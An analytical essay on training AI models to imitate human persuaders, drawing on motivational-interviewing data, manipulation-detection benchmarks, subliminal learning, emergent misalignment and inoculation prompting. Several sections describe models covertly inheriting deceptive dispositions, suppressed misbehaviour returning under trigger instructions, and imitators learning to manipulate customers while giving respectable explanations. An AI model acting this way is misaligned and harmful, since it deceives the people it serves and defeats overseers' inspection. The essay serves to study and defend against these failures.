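Suppose a smoker tells a counsellor that cigarettes calm them down, that their daughter hates the smell, and that they now get out of breath on the stairs. The counsellor might answer, "Your daughter minds, and you're noticing it on the stairs." The smoker did say both things, but the counsellor has left out the calming effect. If the counsellor does this all session, the smoker will hear their reasons for quitting far more often than their reasons for smoking.

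Miller and Rollnick (2009), in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, deny that motivational interviewing is a way of tricking people. They say it cannot create a motivation that the client lacks, and that the change must be in the client's own interest. They consider it unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or get people to consent to research. They also say that the counsellor listens strategically for change talk (the client's own statements in favour of changing) and responds to it selectively.

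Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, doubt that motivational interviewing works only on motives the client already has. They suggest that selectively reinforcing any remark may influence behaviour, even if the remark doesn't reflect what the client values. The counsellor may also keep the client from weighing a choice properly by playing down good reasons against it. *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* considers the reply that the method seems to need a real motive to work on, since it often fails even when skilled counsellors use it. But these failures don't prove that nobody was manipulated in the sessions that succeeded.

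Whether selective reflection counts as manipulation probably depends on what the client knows. A smoker who came for help with quitting, and who knows that the counsellor will dwell on their reasons to quit, has agreed to the influence, but someone who came to talk about stress has not. The words could be identical in both sessions, so a transcript wouldn't show whether the counsellor was manipulating the client.

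Practitioners rely on what they call the spirit of the method to keep their use of it honest. This spirit includes compassion and respect for the client's autonomy. Black and Forsberg argue that it gives too little guidance. A bookmaker could respect a thrill-seeker's autonomy while drawing out the thrill-seeker's reasons to bet. Compassion might rule that out, but a compassionate cancer doctor can still be wrong about whether another round of chemotherapy would be good for a patient.

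The problem is worse for an imitator. A counsellor's compassion affects which goals they will accept as well as what they say, and recordings of good sessions show only goals that the counsellor accepted. An imitator could learn to draw out a person's reasons for doing something and repeat them back, and a gym could then instruct it to draw out reasons for buying a two-year membership. No recording shows a counsellor refusing that job. The imitator might still refuse because of other things it has learned about counsellors, but the recordings give it little reason to.

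### Recordings of good practice

Good recordings of counselling are scarce because real sessions are confidential. The best-known public collection, AnnoMI, contains 133 transcribed sessions of motivational interviewing, 110 showing good practice and 23 showing poor practice. According to *PhilHumans* (2024), the sessions come from professionally made training videos, and therapists labelled what the counsellor was doing in each remark and whether the client was leaning towards change. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) adds that actors played the sessions and that the labels of good and poor practice come from the videos' titles and descriptions.

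AnnoMI is close to what the defenders want, because experts made most of the sessions to show the method at its best. But an actor playing a client can be more cooperative than a real one. An imitator trained on these sessions might handle an agreeable smoker well but have seen little of what honest counsellors do when nothing works.

Less polished data contain more of what motivational interviewing tells counsellors to avoid. *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform* (2022) labelled 14,797 messages from volunteer listeners on the website 7 Cups. The annotators marked 1,918 as persuading and 120 as emphasising the other person's autonomy. Their agreement was 0.950 out of 1 for open questions but 0.424 for persuading, the lowest of the 17 categories, so a developer who wanted to remove the persuading would be relying on the least reliable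 label.

Recent AI counsellors don't yet show what imitating good sessions achieves. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025) reports that GPT-4 on its own did significantly worse than human therapists, although its frequent use of complex reflections, which go beyond repeating the client's words, was a strength. GPT-4 had been through several kinds of training, so these results don't isolate the effect of imitation. *MIThinker* (2026) describes an AI counsellor improved by policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. One of the paper's scales for judging counsellors rates how successfully they elicit change talk. A developer who trained on such a scale would again be optimising for an outcome, and a counsellor could score well by suggesting to clients what they should say.

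### Filtering out manipulation

A company with thousands of recordings will want a model to find the manipulative ones. In 2024 models were poor at this. *MentalManip* had three annotators judge each of 4,000 film dialogues, then tested GPT-4 Turbo on those where all three agreed. The model wrongly flagged 312 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues, often because they contained swearing or other rudeness, and in a separate test it missed about a third of the manipulative ones. Llama 2 13B flagged almost everything. Training it on collections of toxic language did not notably help, but training it on the *MentalManip* dialogues raised its accuracy to 77%. When GPT-4 Turbo had to name the technique, it found 86% of the cases of intimidation but only 40% of those labelled "persuasion or seduction", the category closest to selling.

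Film characters manipulate people more theatrically than salespeople do, and later datasets use more natural speech. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) draws on reality television, and *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos.

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether newer models could detect ten kinds of covert influence, including false consensus, emotional pressure and hidden advertising. They instructed small models to produce each kind on some topics and not on others, so they knew which replies were manipulative. They gave the judging model either a description of the one kind it was looking for, all ten descriptions, or only an instruction to look for manipulation in general.

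| Judge | What it was told | Manipulative replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The one kind to look for | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | Nothing specific | 20% | 19% |
| o3 | The one kind to look for | 22% | 10% |
| o3 | Nothing specific | 52% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | The one kind to look for | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten kinds | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nothing specific | 27% | 10% |

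Without a description, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that neither stronger models nor models that reason at length close the gap. They could read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained away manipulative replies as harmless.

These error rates are a serious problem for an auditor but less so for someone cleaning training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded replies are manipulative. GPT-5.4, if not looking for anything specific, would flag 73 of them along with 990 harmless ones, so an auditor would have to read about 15 flagged replies to find one manipulative one. A company that deleted everything flagged would cut the manipulative share from 1% to 0.3% and lose a tenth of the harmless replies. That seems worthwhile, and the critics' objection would be much weaker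 if a filter's misses were random.

A filter is most likely to miss the tactics that leave the least trace in the words. Suppose that salespeople use a fake deadline on 200 of every 1,000 calls and leave out the cheaper plan on another 200. A filter catches 90% of the deadlines. Without a price list, it can't distinguish an omission from an honest explanation, so it removes 10% of each. This leaves 740 calls, of which 20 use the deadline and 180 leave out the cheaper plan. An AI that imitates these calls will almost never use the deadline, but it will leave out the cheaper plan on 24% of calls instead of 20%. Adding more filters that lack the price list would not reduce that share, because they would keep removing omissions and honest calls at the same rate.

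Customers are also likely to miss what the filter misses, since they don't have the price list either. Manipulation was easier to filter in Srivastav and colleagues' tests than it would be at a sales desk, because each manipulative reply was overt and stood alone. A filter can't remove a tactic spread over a conversation, like the counsellor's habit of repeating only one side, by removing a single reply. A price list would help a filter catch omissions, and comparing many sessions could reveal the counsellor's habit, but someone has to suspect the tactic before they know what to compare.

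Examples that are harmless individually can together teach a model something harmful. In an interview by Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans describes training a model on 90 innocent answers about things like favourite composers, all of which matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model began to call itself Hitler and expressed his political views, which the researchers had carefully kept out of the training data. This could happen because the model had already learned to associate those details with Hitler. Language models have also learned a lot about pushy salespeople. If a company deletes every lie from such a person's calls but keeps the flattery, the time pressure and the questions about who makes the decisions at home, the model might still learn to lie. Nobody seems to have tested this with salespeople, who are far less distinctive than Hitler, but the possibility is a reason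 to remove a dishonest practitioner's recordings entirely instead of editing them.

### Traits that pass through clean data

A careful enough reader could in principle have found the clue in the cases above, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where no such clue existed. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on the rest by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before this training.

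The effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model. Evans's explanation is that a change that makes a model prefer owls, for example, also slightly alters the numbers it produces. A copy of the same model trained to produce those numbers partly repeats the change, and so comes to prefer owls too. In a model with a different internal structure, the same numbers may have no connection to owls.

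Hidden transmission matters more for copying AI persuaders than for copying people, because an AI persuader can share a base model with its imitator. A salesperson's greed may show in their word choice, and a model can learn that as it learns any other pattern. But a salesperson shares no base model with the imitator, so nothing links their filler words to greed in the imitator's parameters. If a company trains a chatbot on sales, finds that it lies, deletes every lie from its transcripts, and trains a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest, the new chatbot could still inherit some of the old one's disposition to lie through text that no filter would flag.

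Data from human practitioners may also include text written by a language model. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) describes PsyDial, which contains 2,382 Chinese counselling dialogues based on real sessions. To protect privacy, its makers regenerated all the patients' lines, and a language model polished the counsellors' lines. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) provides conversations between real smokers and a chatbot. A developer who trains on such data should know which model wrote or edited it, and preferably build the imitator on a different model.

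Using an AI judge to filter demonstrations could introduce manipulation in another way. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models only on their own answers, which a judge with a hidden preference had scored. The students picked up the preference even though the answers had no visible connection to it. They detected no transfer when they built the judge on another model.

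It is uncertain how much of this would happen in practice. Nief and colleagues find that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model's parameters instead of the parameters themselves, and that it disappears when they train the whole model. It also depends on the student having the same standing instructions in training and in testing. In one experiment, the student named wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% if the instructions matched, but in only 13% if the researchers left them out. But a company may well use LoRA to save money, and give its chatbot the same instructions in training and in use.

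Using a different base model may not always be enough either. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered many subjects. Most experiments test for favourite animals, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that these can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or has only become more likely to mention the animal. A disposition to deceive customers might transfer less easily than a word like "owl".

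### Training on manipulation without learning it

A developer can also keep the manipulative recordings and change what the model learns from them. For example, the developer can label each call as honest or manipulative during training, then ask the model for an honest call in use. An ideal imitator would then behave like the calls labelled honest, as if the company had deleted the others, but it could still learn product knowledge and small talk from the manipulative calls. However, any manipulative call that a filter would have missed would now be labelled honest, so the imitator would hide the cheaper plan as often as it would after filtering.

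Inoculation prompting (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, *Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) uses the label differently. It gives the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then removes that instruction when the model is in use. In one test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on them gave Spanish answers to about 60% of new questions. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before only the Spanish examples, the trained model reliably answered in French.

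Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model would mention a fake deadline with probability 0.01, but with probability 0.6 if told that it is a salesperson who invents deadlines. The imitation loss on a recorded lie is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.5 with it. Because the loss is already low with the instruction, training should change the model's general behaviour much less.

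In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated ways. Models trained to write insecure computer code, for example, may praise Nazis. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this, but the models still wrote insecure code, even when the instruction was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the instruction was about malice in general and not about code. Similarly, a general instruction about evil salespeople might stop an imitator from becoming generally dishonest but not from using the midnight deadline. To suppress that tactic, the company would probably have to describe it in the instruction, which it can do only for tactics it has noticed.

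The suppressed behaviour can also come back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on the Hitler answers with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, most of these models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the prompt restored, the inoculated models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the behaviour back. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked better, and only very similar instructions made the behaviour return.

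A company that inoculated its sales model with "You invent deadlines to close sales" might later add "Never invent deadlines" to the live instructions, which could trigger the lie it was meant to prevent. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a newer version of inoculation that ties the bad behaviour to an invented word, and finds that instructions containing the word still increase misbehaviour, often even when they negate the word. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible fix, which is to train the inoculated model to give its normal answers when the old instruction reappears.

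Dubiński and colleagues found less of this problem when the model had written its own training examples. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. Restoring the inoculation prompt then produced misaligned answers to other questions 12% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 22% if another model had. In other models, the problem grew as the training text became less like what the model would have written. This is a drawback for training a model to imitate human persuaders, because a recording of a salesperson is useful mainly where it differs from what the model would have said.

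Diluting the bad examples with good ones is no safer. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when it was asked to format its answers like code, 22% of them were misaligned. An imitator could similarly pass every general test of honesty and still lie when a conversation sounds like the calls in which its demonstrators lied. Any test of an imitator trained on cleaned demonstrations should therefore include conversations that closely resemble the worst recordings.

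### Asking practitioners for their reasons

All these methods try to judge a remark from the outside, whereas Paul Christiano proposed having demonstrators explain themselves. *Imitation and justification*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses the board game Go as an example. A human gives a reason for each move, and the AI learns to reproduce both the move and the reason. In use, the AI produces both, then discards the reason.

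The demonstrators' reasons should speed up learning, because they show features of the situation that the moves alone don't. A counsellor who writes "I pressed this client because they relapsed last time" supplies a fact missing from the recording, although the imitator will also need such facts when it is used. Reasons also make mistakes easier to find. They help an evaluator who has to tell human from machine, like Eva in Christiano's earlier game, to reject strange actions that serve no purpose a human would claim to have.

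Christiano also describes a version with a critic, in which Alice proposes an action and justifies it, and Bob attacks the justification. Both players learn to imitate a human in the same role, and nobody scores the argument. If humans usually win their arguments, the players learn to win theirs too. After training, only Alice's proposed action matters.

At an honest sales desk this could work well. A salesperson would write, "I mentioned midnight because the price list changes tomorrow", and Bob could check the list. At a dishonest one, nobody on commission is likely to write, "I made up a deadline because the customer was wavering." They would write that the customer needed a little encouragement to decide. If $j$ is the stated reason, the imitator now minimises

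$$-\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(j \mid s, a)$$

and neither term measures whether $j$ is why the salesperson did $a$. The company would be training a system to manipulate customers and to give respectable explanations for it, which could make the manipulation harder for an inspector to find.

Practitioners can honestly give the wrong reasons for what they do. The therapist Carl Rogers strongly opposed rewarding clients for saying particular things. Miller and Rollnick mention that Charles Truax, one of Rogers's own students, published findings in 1966 suggesting that Rogers did this himself. If Rogers had annotated those sessions, he would presumably have described unconditional acceptance, while an AI imitating the transcripts would have learned to reward clients selectively.

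Miller's own experience is more encouraging. He had followed the rules behind motivational interviewing without being aware of them until Norwegian colleagues, doing much the same job as Bob, drew them out. Persistent questioning can sometimes uncover a practitioner's real rules, which someone can then check against the recordings, as Truax did with Rogers. If a salesperson claims to mention midnight only when the price is rising, a week of recordings would test that claim. Stated reasons are most useful when they predict something an inspector can check, and a reason like "I wanted what was best for the customer" predicts very little.

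### How much useful influence would be lost

Removing some tactics would not make an imitator less effective. According to Gates and colleagues, research has linked arguing, shaming, criticising and unsolicited advice to worse results in behaviour change, so an imitator of counsellors would probably do better without them. In the charity conversations, emotional appeals had almost no association with donations on average. At the sales desk, the company would lose 40 sales in every 1,000 calls by being honest, but those customers would not be worse off, because they bought only because of a lie.

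A crude filter could weaken an AI counsellor more than honesty does. If it mistakes swearing and distress for manipulation, as GPT-4 Turbo often did with rudeness, it will delete the sessions in which clients were angriest or most upset. An AI counsellor trained on the remaining sessions would have little practice with the people who most need a good counsellor. Rewriting skilled practice as a safe script may also weaken it. Miller and Rollnick cite a review in which studies of motivational interviewing without a manual found twice the effect of studies with one. In one trial, the manual required every client to make a plan for change by the end of a single session, whereas a skilled counsellor would have stopped when a client was not ready. About a third were not ready, and their commitment fell back to zero when the planning began.

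Selective reflection is the hardest case, because it may be both the most questionable part of the method and a large part of why it works. Miller and Rollnick describe an alternative, the decisional balance, in which the counsellor explores the reasons for and against change equally. They use it when they don't want to influence the client's choice. An imitator trained only on such sessions would be harder to accuse of manipulation, but it might help fewer people stop smoking.

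A counsellor could instead stay selective but say so at the start, telling the smoker, "I'm going to concentrate on your reasons for quitting. Is that all right?" The smoker would then know about the selectivity and have a chance to refuse. Researchers could compare how well the three styles work by having experienced counsellors record sessions in each, training a separate imitator on each style, and randomly assigning smokers who want to quit to one of the imitators. If the open style helped as many people stay off cigarettes for six months as the usual covert one, developers would have little reason to copy the covert style.
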